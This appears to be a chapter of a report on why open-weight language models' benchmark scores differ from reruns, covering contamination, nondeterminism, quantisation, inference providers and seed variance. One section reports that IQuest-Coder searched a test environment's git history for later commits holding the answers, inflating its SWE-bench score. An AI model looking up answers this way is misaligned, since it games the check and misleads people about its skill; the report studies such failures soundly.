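The scoring bug therefore accounts for nine points on one test and four on another. It can't explain why the first files performed so badly, and the later figures came from someone involved in the project. Within days, outsiders could establish that the announced scores had not come from the model people were downloading.

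### IQuest-Coder: a faulty test environment

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a known bug in a real program. The program comes with its git folder, which stores the history of every change. Programmers fixed these bugs long ago, so the test software has to delete the later part of the history to keep the model from looking up the answer.

At the start of 2026, IQuestLab released an open-weight coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, and reported a score of 81.4% on this benchmark. It also published step-by-step records of the model's work on each task. Users who read them saw that the model had searched the git folder for later changes that contained the fix. A Hacker News commenter assumed this was an honest oversight, because a developer who meant to cheat would be unlikely to publish the evidence.

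IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the test environment, which did not fully hide later changes. The maintainers of SWE-bench had already fixed this problem, which a member of their team called "simply a classic bug" in another Hacker News discussion. IQuestLab repeated the test in the official environment and published a new score of 76.2%, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*.

The 5.2-point correction equals 26 of the test's 500 tasks. Some of that could be ordinary variation between runs, which Bjarnason and colleagues found can amount to several points on this benchmark, but the trajectories show that the fault was real. The correction also changed the ranking, moving the model's score from above to below the 77.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading closed model.

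Independent testers guard against this fault in different ways. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, describes a setup that removes all history after the date of the original bug report and gives the model no network access. The score alone would not have revealed the problem with IQuest-Coder. Other developers who used the old environment may have inflated scores too, and if they kept their trajectories private, outsiders can't check.

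### Contamination

A model's training data can also include benchmark tasks or their answers, which is called contamination. This is often accidental, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages and code, and people post benchmark questions online. The most direct test is to search the training data, but outsiders rarely have it, so they look for indirect signs.

SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to memorization, because its tasks come from twelve popular public repositories that also contain the human-written fixes. When OpenAI researchers gave leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hints about some of the tasks, every model could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers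 to do the same.

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them, such as tests that reject correct repairs. Such tests lower scores while contamination raises them, so a score of 80% may overstate or understate a model's skill. A model that recalls some repairs might have solved those tasks anyway, so its recall doesn't show how much memory raised its score. Evidence of contamination in closed models doesn't establish that a particular open-weight model has the same problem, although its developer probably trained it on much of the same public code.

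Another sign of contamination is a large gain on an old test that vanishes on a new one. AIME is an annual exam, so Hochlehnert and colleagues could compare the 2024 questions with those from 2025. They did this for models trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 |

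The 2025 exam may have been harder, so the lower scores in the 2025 column aren't suspicious in themselves. The gains over the starting model are more informative. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 questions but lost about one on the 2025 questions. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 questions and 0.1 on the 2025 questions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, a broader term than contamination. The training data may have included the 2024 questions, or the developers may have trained many versions and kept the one that did best on the 2024 exam. Either would produce the same pattern. Overfitting explains some models' results better than others'. FastCuRL, in the earlier table, gained 7.6 points on the 2024 exam and 4.7 on the 2025 exam, so its improvement looks real, but smaller than the 2024 scores suggest. OpenThinker, trained on worked solutions from a stronger model,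 gained about 18 points over its starting model on both exams.

Testers can also write a benchmark and keep it private. CAISI did this with PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI's results for four models, from its GLM-5.2 assessment and its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, are:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
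|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 73% | 41% |

The two open-weight models are four or five points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 to 18 points behind on the private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, has almost the same pair of scores, so the pattern isn't limited to open-weight models. There are at least two possible explanations, and the table isn't enough to choose between them. All three models may have been trained on SWE-bench tasks, which would have raised their public scores. Or rewriting a whole program could be harder than repairing one fault, and so separate strong models from weaker ones more clearly.

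### Government tests of open-weight models

CAISI downloads open-weight models from Hugging Face and runs them on its own servers, so its results apply to the published files. It has reproduced several developers' scores. It matched Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. CAISI (2026) also matched DeepSeek's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond.

These matches are good signs for the developers, but CAISI reran the scores to make sure that it had set up the models correctly. If its first attempt had produced a lower number, it would have had reason to suspect its own settings and correct them. A match therefore shows that the developer's score can be reproduced with the published weights and the recommended settings. It isn't a random check of the developer's whole table.

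DeepSeek's own results indicated that V4 Pro was about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. But CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

To combine the results of different benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

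pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and maths. On its final scale, 200 more points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and Opus 4.6 has 999, so the odds for Opus 4.6 are about three times as high.

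Nearly all of that difference comes from three of the nine benchmarks, none of which were in DeepSeek's report. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on a set of hacking challenges, by 16 on PortBench and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Of the remaining six benchmarks, it is ahead on four and at most five points behind on the other two.

CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. The list still reflects a choice about what to measure. Hacking counts for a fifth of the total, so the ranking would be of little use to a maths teacher. Contamination is not the whole explanation for the difference in results, because the hacking challenges are public. DeepSeek's individual scores could all be correct, but its overall comparison could still be too favourable because it left out the areas where its model was weaker.

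Assessments of GLM-5.2 differ in a similar way. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the same two open-weight models on 70 narrow hacking tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, and CAISI reached the same conclusion about its hacking skills. The two results together are more convincing than either alone, but readers can't use them to judge Z.ai's honesty because Z.ai had not published any hacking scores.

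*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different measure, a combined index from Artificial Analysis. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3 matched a score that a closed model had first reached 95 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, the lag was 175 days. Several other leading open-weight models were between two and six months behind when they were released. Estimates of the lag depend on the benchmarks as well as the models, so a figure like "eight months behind" is hard to interpret without the list of tests.

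Even official figures for the same model can differ. CAISI's assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software attacks, with an error of 0.9 points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month, gives it 24%. The difference is almost three times the stated error. A different token budget or averaging method could explain it. The difference is small compared with Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2, but large enough to reverse the order of two closer models.

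### How much of the gap has an explanation

Nobody has determined how much errors, chance and selection each contribute to the differences in the Evaluation Cards database. This cannot be done from the database alone, because 96.5% of the entries lack basic settings. The individual cases allow some estimates.

In a few cases, the effect of an error on the score is known. The open git history added about five points to IQuest-Coder's score, give or take the variation between runs. The bug in Reflection 70B's scoring code added nine points on MATH. An error by the independent tester lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by seven points. Investigators could calculate these amounts because someone published trajectories, released code or repeated the test with one thing changed.

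On small tests, chance alone can produce large differences between scores. In the rerun by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or 6.8 points, and will exceed the audit's 5-point threshold about 46% of the time. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with the 1.6-point error from the earlier example, the difference will exceed 5 points only about 3% of the time. If most of the audit's 181 groups were single runs of tiny tests, chance alone could produce nearly the rate of disagreement the audit found, but on large benchmarks a 5-point gap almost always has another cause.

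The choice of benchmarks or model version has the largest documented effect on how models compare overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is two months or eight depending on the benchmarks chosen, even if every individual score is correct. Llama 4 Maverick ranked second or 32nd depending on the version used. These effects can't be expressed as a percentage of the gap between scores, because one is measured in months and the other in ranks.

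Contamination is the hardest cause of a score gap to separate from the others. A model that does well on public tests and badly on new ones may have a real but narrow skill that the new tests don't require. An outsider with only the weights can show that a score doesn't carry over to new tasks, but usually can't show why.

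## Why the same weights score differently when compressed, hosted or retrained

The scores on a model card are for one checkpoint, usually run on the developer's own machines. Many people instead download a compressed copy, pay an inference provider to run the model, or train it further on their own data. Even someone who runs the original files with the developer's settings can get different answers, because rounding errors can vary between runs.

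### Rounding and the order of addition

Software commonly runs language models in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. With so few digits, a total can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each result rounds back down to 1. A 32-bit format, FP32, gives about 1.0043 either way.

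At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so these small differences usually have no effect, but they can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, both had about 46.65%, with "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points. A different word can then change everything the model writes after it.

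*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the changing order of additions to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together, in a batch. In a large batch, each core of the chip can work out whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine their partial totals, which changes the order of the additions. Users can't see how many other people are using the server, so to them the answers seem to vary at random.

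Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the order to how a chip schedules its parallel work. Thinking Machines quotes their explanation but considers it incomplete, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the chips but not the timing, so their measurements fit either account.

Thinking Machines also sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test, such routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

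### The effect on benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues tested four small open-weight models at a temperature of 0 on twelve set-ups to measure how much this affects scores. The set-ups combined two types of chip, two or four chips at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores across the set-ups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
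|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

A 9.15-point difference on AIME 2024 is almost three of its 30 questions, while scores on the 500-question MATH-500 varied by about a point. A one-point gap on a large test is therefore no reason to suspect the developer, even if both scores came from the same files at a temperature of 0.

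Reasoning models varied more because they write much longer answers, which contain more near ties. In BF16, over 90% of the first model's answers on MATH-500 diverged between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the diverging answers must still have reached the same result, or the scores would have varied far more.

Yuan and colleagues also found variation at a temperature of 0.7. When they averaged 16 runs on AIME 2024, the first model's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. They attribute this mainly to limited precision, but random sampling alone would make averages of 16 runs differ by roughly that much. In the rerun by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a smaller model from the same series had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between single runs, which works out to 4.8 / √16 = 1.2 points for an average of 16. With 64 runs, the first model varied more in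 FP32 than in BF16. At temperatures above 0, rounding mostly stops people from reproducing a run exactly, and probably adds little to the variation from random sampling.

Running a model entirely in 32-bit precision (FP32) would make scores at a temperature of 0 almost perfectly repeatable, but it would double the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues wrote a patch for vLLM that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 before each calculation. This method needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as consistent. Few testers seem to take such precautions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that people still treat a temperature of 0 as repeatable when running evaluations or using a language model as a judge. A judge model could therefore give the same answer a different grade on a busy server.

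### How quantisation works

Quantisation reduces the precision of the stored weights themselves. In a simple version, the software takes a small group of weights and divides the size of the largest one into equal steps. It stores each weight as a whole number of steps, and stores the step size once for the group. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127. With 4 bits, they run from −7 to 7. For a group of four weights, the results are:

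| Original weight | Stored in 8 bits | Value when used | Stored in 4 bits | Value when used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 127 | 0.8200 | 7 | 0.8200 |
| −0.31 | −48 | −0.3099 | −3 | −0.3514 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.0517 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.47 | −73 | −0.4713 | −4 | −0.4686 |

If the model multiplies each weight by 1 and adds the results, the total is 0.09 with the original weights, 0.0904 with the 8-bit weights and 0 with the 4-bit weights. Real layers add thousands of products, so many of the rounding errors cancel out.

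One unusually large weight can make the rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If the group also contained a weight of 8.2, the 4-bit steps would be ten times larger, and −0.31, 0.05 and −0.47 would all become 0. Smaller groups limit this error. With a one-byte step size for every 32 weights, a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B would need about 15 gigabytes instead of 56.

Some developers publish their official weights at low precision, so low precision doesn't necessarily mean that a copy is inferior. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the original formats of several models. GLM-5.3 uses 8 bits. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K3 store their experts, which hold most of the weights, in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. K3 also stores one step size for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. At that rate, its 2.8 trillion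 weights would take up 1.49 terabytes. The repository is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, mostly because Moonshot left some parts at 16 bits. If Moonshot ran its benchmarks on these same weights, its scores already include any loss from the rounding. They don't include any further loss that occurs when someone else rounds the weights afterwards.

### What compression costs, and copied scores

Compression may explain why one provider's copy of a model scored far below the rest. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b at eleven inference providers on the 2025 AIME exam. The typical score was 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 questions, but CompactifAI scored 36.7%, or 11 questions. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, links the low score to compression, citing a press release in which CompactifAI advertised "highly-compressed versions"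 of leading models that kept their original accuracy. His explanation is plausible, but the test didn't compare compressed and uncompressed weights in the same software, so a fault in CompactifAI's service could also have lowered the score. The result is a good reason to distrust promises of unchanged accuracy. But CompactifAI's method may involve more than rounding, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy an ordinary 4-bit copy loses.

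The loss also depends on the task. Artificial Analysis names quantisation as a possible cause of low scores on its test of hard reasoning. For its tests of tool calls and long documents, it names other causes, such as badly formatted calls and truncated input. Moonshot AI includes the AIME exam in its own checks partly because long answers reveal damage from quantisation that does not show up in short benchmarks. Suppose rounding causes a mistake that ruins the answer once per 100,000 tokens. An answer of 500 tokens would avoid such a mistake 99.5% of the time, but one of 50,000 tokens would avoid it only about 61% of the time. The real effect should be milder, because reasoning models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

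If a converter changed only the file format and left every weight the same, the original's benchmark scores should still apply to the copy, as long as it has the right chat template. If the converter rounded the weights, readers can't assume those scores apply until someone has tested the copy. A fair test runs both models in the same software with the same settings, and includes some tasks with long answers. Willison, who regularly runs compressed models on his laptop, finds the effect of rounding hard to quantify.

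Sometimes it isn't clear which original model the scores should come from. Experts who checked 200 records for Lu and colleagues could identify one specific original model in 56 cases and at least the model family in 158. The check was meant to test the researchers' method, so these figures aren't estimates for the whole hub.

### Different providers of gpt-oss

People who pay an inference provider usually can't inspect the provider's model files or settings. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the AIME exam 32 times at each provider, with reasoning effort set to high. The median score was 93.3% at each of six providers, 90.0% at Parasail, 86.7% at Groq, 83.3% at Amazon and 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure.

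A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure had scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort, so every request got medium effort. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3%. Amazon had fallen to 80.0%, and Google's Vertex service, newly added to the chart, scored 83.3%. OpenAI also published a compatibility test so that providers could check details such as the format of tool calls.

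A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a regular index. The company runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference. It then puts three tests to every provider: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 25 questions about long documents. It repeats each test between 3 and 25 times. If T, R and L are a provider's scores on the three tests and T₀, R₀ and L₀ are the reference scores, then:

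index = (T/T₀ + R/R₀ + L/L₀) / 3

Some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-calling tasks, against 37% for the reference, because they handled the calls differently. A provider with only this weakness would have an index of (0.59 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 86%. Other services produced far less reasoning than the reference at the same effort setting. The main problem with GLM-5.2 was providers' limits on reply length. Providers with the strictest limits cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and scored at most half the reference score on the hard questions. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

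Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 providers using the version of the index introduced in November 2026. These six include the highest and lowest scores:

| Provider | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | $0.35 |
| CoreWeave | 100% | $0.07 |
| DeepInfra | 98% | $0.09 |
| Groq | 90% | $0.32 |
| Together AI | 81% | $0.35 |
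| Google Vertex | 78% | $0.21 |

The two cheapest services in the table score close to the reference, so a low price doesn't have to mean a worse model. Together AI was among the best on the AIME exam in 2025, but a provider can handle long maths answers well and still have trouble with tool calls or long documents. Chance can push a score a few points above the reference, which is why Artificial Analysis publishes a confidence interval with each result. Amazon's 104% therefore doesn't mean that its copy is better than OpenAI's weights.

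Artificial Analysis chose hard questions to bring out differences between providers, so an index of 78% doesn't mean that customers will see 22% more mistakes in everyday work. The 25 questions about long documents count for a third of the index, and the company corrected the answers to two of them in November.

### Moonshot's checks on its vendors

Moonshot AI has a commercial interest in such comparisons because it competes with other providers to sell access to its models. It also gets the blame when a badly configured service makes Kimi look weak. Its first public check, released after complaints about Kimi K2, focuses on tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program sends the same conversations to a provider and to Moonshot's own service, then compares the responses.

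One measure is whether the calls are in a valid format. The other is whether the provider's model calls a tool in the same situations as Moonshot's:

similarity (F1) = 2 × requests where both call a tool / (calls by Moonshot's service + calls by the provider)

For example, if Moonshot's service calls a tool in 1,300 requests, the provider's in 1,200, and both call one in the same 1,000 requests, the similarity is (2 × 1,000) / (1,300 + 1,200) = 80%. Moonshot's pass mark is only about 73%. It has to be well below 100% because Moonshot runs the test at a temperature of 1.0, where two runs of the same service often differ in when they call a tool.

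Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* shows why one measure isn't enough. In its November 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, all 1,703 tool calls from the provider Fireworks were valid, but that was 13% fewer calls than the 1,958 from Moonshot's own service. Some gaps were much larger for Kimi K2, where a third-party summary, SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, lists three vendors with similarities to Moonshot's service of 70.49%, 49.12% and 48.93%. These figures don't show whether the vendors had compressed the model, since calls can also go missing for other reasons. When a vLLM engineer ran the original K2 files, a faulty template caused most of the calls to be missing.

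Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks that the company published with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot had found that many complaints about low scores came from users' own settings, so it fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 whenever the model reasons. This is probably why K2.6 rejects a temperature of 0. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' services.

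The new checks first test whether a provider enforces these settings. A provider that passes goes on to a five-minute test of reading text in images, a harder test with images, the 2025 AIME exam, the tool-calling check and a programming benchmark. Moonshot gives its own scores on three of the tests for comparison, including 98.4% on AIME. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Outsiders can run everything except the programming benchmark, which needs an environment that Moonshot hasn't released.

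Kimi K3 came out after these changes, and its providers' results are much closer together. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* lists eleven services with indexes from 95% to 101%. Moonshot's checks may have helped, but providers have also had another year to improve their software.

### Retraining: one score from many possible models

People who train a model on their own data get new weights, and they can learn little about how those weights perform from the score on the original card. Even with the same data and settings, two training runs produce different models, because the software uses random numbers to order the training examples and to set the starting values of any new weights. A number called the seed determines these random numbers.

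Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, looked at how model cards deal with this variation. From the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026, they took the top 100 and a random 200 of the others. Two models in each group had no card. Among the rest, they found:

| The card | Random sample (198 cards) | Top 100 (98 cards) |
|---|---|---|
| lists training settings such as the learning rate | 65% | 34% |
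| gives the seed | 56% | 22% |
| uses the automatic Trainer template | 51% | 16% |
| gives benchmark or test scores | 73% | 49% |
| gives results from more than one training run | 1.5% | 0 |
| reports how often training fails | 0 | 0 |

Most of the seeds were 42, the default that the template prints automatically. Two cards disclosed that the published model was the best of three runs. Someone who repeats the training once should expect a lower score than such a card reports, because their run hasn't been selected as the best of several.

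### 2,124 training runs

Choi and colleagues use "recipe" to mean everything that determines the outcome of training apart from chance, including the base model, data, settings and software. To find out how often recipes fail, they trained nine models, from the 110-million-weight BERT-base to the 14-billion-weight Qwen3-14B, to detect made-up answers to questions. Each model learned from 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples, which makes 36 recipes. They ran each recipe 59 times and counted a run as a failure if it scored below 70%. Guessing would score 50%.

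For RoBERTa-large with 2,000 examples, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 scored below 70%, several of them close to chance. The average was 88.4%, but almost none of the models scored near that. A detector from a failed run might never flag an answer, and its owner could wrongly assume there was nothing to flag.

Choi and colleagues then compared ways of deciding whether a recipe is reliable, allowing at most one failure in ten runs:

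| Approve a recipe if | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Approved despite failing in over 10% of the 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average is at least 70% | 27 | 27 | 15 |
| the average minus two standard deviations is at least 70% | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| no more than 10% of runs failed | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| the upper bound on the failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The average approved 15 recipes that failed too often. The second and third rules did well with 59 runs but approved more recipes after only five. A recipe that fails in one run in five still has a 33% chance of showing no failures in five runs. Choi and colleagues recommend the rule in the last row.

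### Recipe cards

One proposal is to add a recipe card to the model card. Before training, the publisher writes down the recipe, the test data, the lowest acceptable score, the highest acceptable failure rate and the number of runs. The publisher must then count every run, including runs it would normally discard. The card also records who chose these limits and who accepted them for a particular use.

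The bound on the failure rate comes from asking how likely a good record would be if the recipe were bad. If each run fails with probability β, the chance of no failures in N runs is (1 − β)^N. For a failure rate of 5% and 59 runs:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

A recipe that fails in at least 5% of runs would produce 59 successes in a row at most about one time in twenty. A publisher that sees 59 straight successes can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. At 90% confidence, the level on the example cards, the bound is 3.8%. Showing with 99% confidence that a recipe fails in less than 1% of runs takes at least 459 runs.

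If k runs fail, the bound is the largest β for which the chance of k or fewer failures is still at least δ, where δ is 10% for 90% confidence:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(N, j) βʲ (1 − β)^(N−j) ≥ δ

DeBERTa-v3-base, trained on 500 examples, failed in 3 of 59 runs, or 5%. The upper bound on its failure rate is 11.0%, so the card reads "not established" for a limit of 10%. The recipe may still meet that limit, but 59 runs were too few to tell. With that many runs, a recipe with a true failure rate of 5% would pass only 43% of the time. A publisher would need 128 runs for an 80% chance of passing.

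A model that trains reliably on one dataset may fail on another. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs when trained on 500 question-and-answer examples, but with similar training it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues and 5 of 29 on summaries. The training settings matter too. Mistral-7B failed in 21% of runs under one recipe and in 2% under another that trained for longer in smaller steps. These failure rates can't be applied to the whole hub, because all 36 recipes were for one narrow task and some of the settings were evidently poor.

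The 59 runs took about 7 minutes for BERT-base and 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B, so they are practical for models of this size. Few developers could afford to repeat the post-training of a model like GLM-5.3 even 22 times, the minimum for a 10% limit at 90% confidence. Recipe cards therefore suit small models that people retrain often, such as a hospital's classifier or the models that a fine-tuning service makes for its customers.

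Anyone with suitable test data can also check the model they have just trained and retrain it until it passes. At a failure rate of one in five, this takes 1.25 runs on average, far fewer than 59. Choi and colleagues reply that such a check shows whether to use one particular model, while the failure rate helps a customer decide whether to adopt the recipe at all. Their argument is strongest where software retrains models automatically and nobody tests each one.

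Publishers have little reason to publicize their failures, so Choi and colleagues expect hubs, buyers and regulators to press for disclosure. Hugging Face could add the fields to the automatic template. An auditor with the recipe and the data could use a few runs to show that a card is badly wrong, but no outsider can confirm that the publisher counted every run it made.

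## Rerunning a score and recording it in public

A reader who doubts a benchmark score can rerun the benchmark on the same weights. For a small model, this takes one rented chip. Hugging Face's *Stop benchmarking inference providers* (2026) includes a script that runs GPQA Diamond on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with about 8 billion weights.

### Preparing and running the test

Before starting, the tester should note the model's commit hash and request that revision. The benchmark's data can change too. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen tests from Stanford's HELM and compared the scores with the official records question by question. They couldn't make this comparison for one test, Entity Matching, because the official run and the rerun had selected different examples. Both had followed the same procedure, but the data-processing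 software had changed the order of the rows.

The tester then needs the developer's settings: the prompt, the number of worked examples, the temperature, top-p, the token limit, the reasoning effort and the number of runs. They may be in the card's footnotes, the technical report or the evaluation code. If one is missing, the tester can ask on the model's discussion page, or use the default in generation_config.json and say so when reporting the result.

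The best harness for checking a score is the one the developer used. If the developer doesn't name it, several open programs are available. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness has hundreds of tasks and is common in academic papers. Inspect, made by the UK AI Security Institute, can test models on the tester's own machine or through many companies' services, according to the institute's *Model Providers*. Hugging Face's program, Lighteval, has thousands of ready-made tasks and gives results for each question, according to the company's *Lighteval*.

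With EleutherAI's harness, the command for this test could look like this:

```
lm_eval --model hf \
  --model_args pretrained=Qwen/Qwen3-8B,revision=<commit hash> \
  --tasks gpqa_diamond_cot_zeroshot --apply_chat_template \
  --gen_kwargs do_sample=True,temperature=0.6,top_p=0.95,max_gen_toks=32768 \
  --log_samples --output_path results
```

The fourth line is for the developer's settings, and the values here are only examples. The last line saves every answer.

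Hugging Face advises testers to load the weights themselves, because a test through an inference provider measures that company's service as well as the model. Artificial Analysis has since published some data to support this in its index of providers. But two of Hugging Face's own guides use inference providers, *Evaluating models with Inspect* and the first example in *Evaluate your model with Inspect-AI*.

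### Comparing the results

If the two scores differ by no more than chance would produce, the gap needs no explanation. With the 2.2-point error from the earlier GPQA Diamond example, a gap of less than about four points between two single runs is weak evidence of a problem.

To explain larger gaps, the tester needs the logs. In the HELM rerun, the official records for Pythia, an older open model, contained only empty answers on one reasoning test, all scored zero. The rerun produced real text and low scores above zero. Someone who saw only the averages might have suspected the rerun, although the fault was in the official run. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the mismatches to random sampling. They could not explain every small disagreement, because the official records lacked some details of how HELM's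 operators had run the models.

A useful report of a rerun gives the revisions of the model and the benchmark, the harness version, the settings, the hardware, the number of runs and a link to the logs.

### The cost for a small model

Qwen3-8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on an NVIDIA L4, a chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face's script runs on a rented L4 through HF Jobs, the company's service for running programs on its computers. The script uses only 100 of the 198 questions, limits each answer to 2,048 tokens and doesn't specify a revision. Qwen3-8B normally reasons at length before answering, so the token limit would cut off many answers. The script is a good way to learn the tools, but a low score from it would not be a reason to doubt Alibaba's reported score.

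The article doesn't give a running time or a price, but a rough estimate is possible:

time = questions × runs × tokens per answer / tokens per second

| | Hugging Face's script | Fuller test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 198 |
| Runs | 1 | 5 |
| Tokens per answer | 2,048 (the limit) | 8,000 (assumed average) |
| Tokens per second, all requests together | 200 (assumed) | 100 (assumed) |
| Time | 17 minutes | 22 hours |
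| Cost at $1.50 an hour | $0.43 | $33 |

The second speed is lower because long answers take up more memory, so the chip can work on fewer at once. The hourly price comes from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which uses it for an A10, a chip with the same amount of memory. Real times could easily be half or double these, and downloading the model adds a few minutes, but a student could still afford the fuller test.

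### Very large models and agents

Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. An NVIDIA H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 20 chips. Servers usually hold eight, so a tester has to rent three servers, or 24 chips. At Hugging Face's price of $2.50 per H100 an hour, that costs $60 an hour, even while the tester is loading the files or correcting mistakes. The tester also has to make the three servers work as one, which few people know how to do.

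Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, and Moonshot's checks for it take 240 chip-hours, which would cost $600 at the same price. A university group could pay that, but most individual readers wouldn't. Those readers could instead pay a provider whose results closely match those from the official weights, and name the provider in their report.

Benchmarks for agents are expensive even when someone else runs the model, because each task may take hundreds of steps and every step uses more tokens. In April 2026, Hugging Face listed costs of up to $1,600 for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified and up to $2,829 for GAIA, a test of general assistants. PaperBench, in which agents reproduce the results of 20 research papers, cost about $9,500. The agent cost about $400 per paper, and the language model that graded its work added $66.

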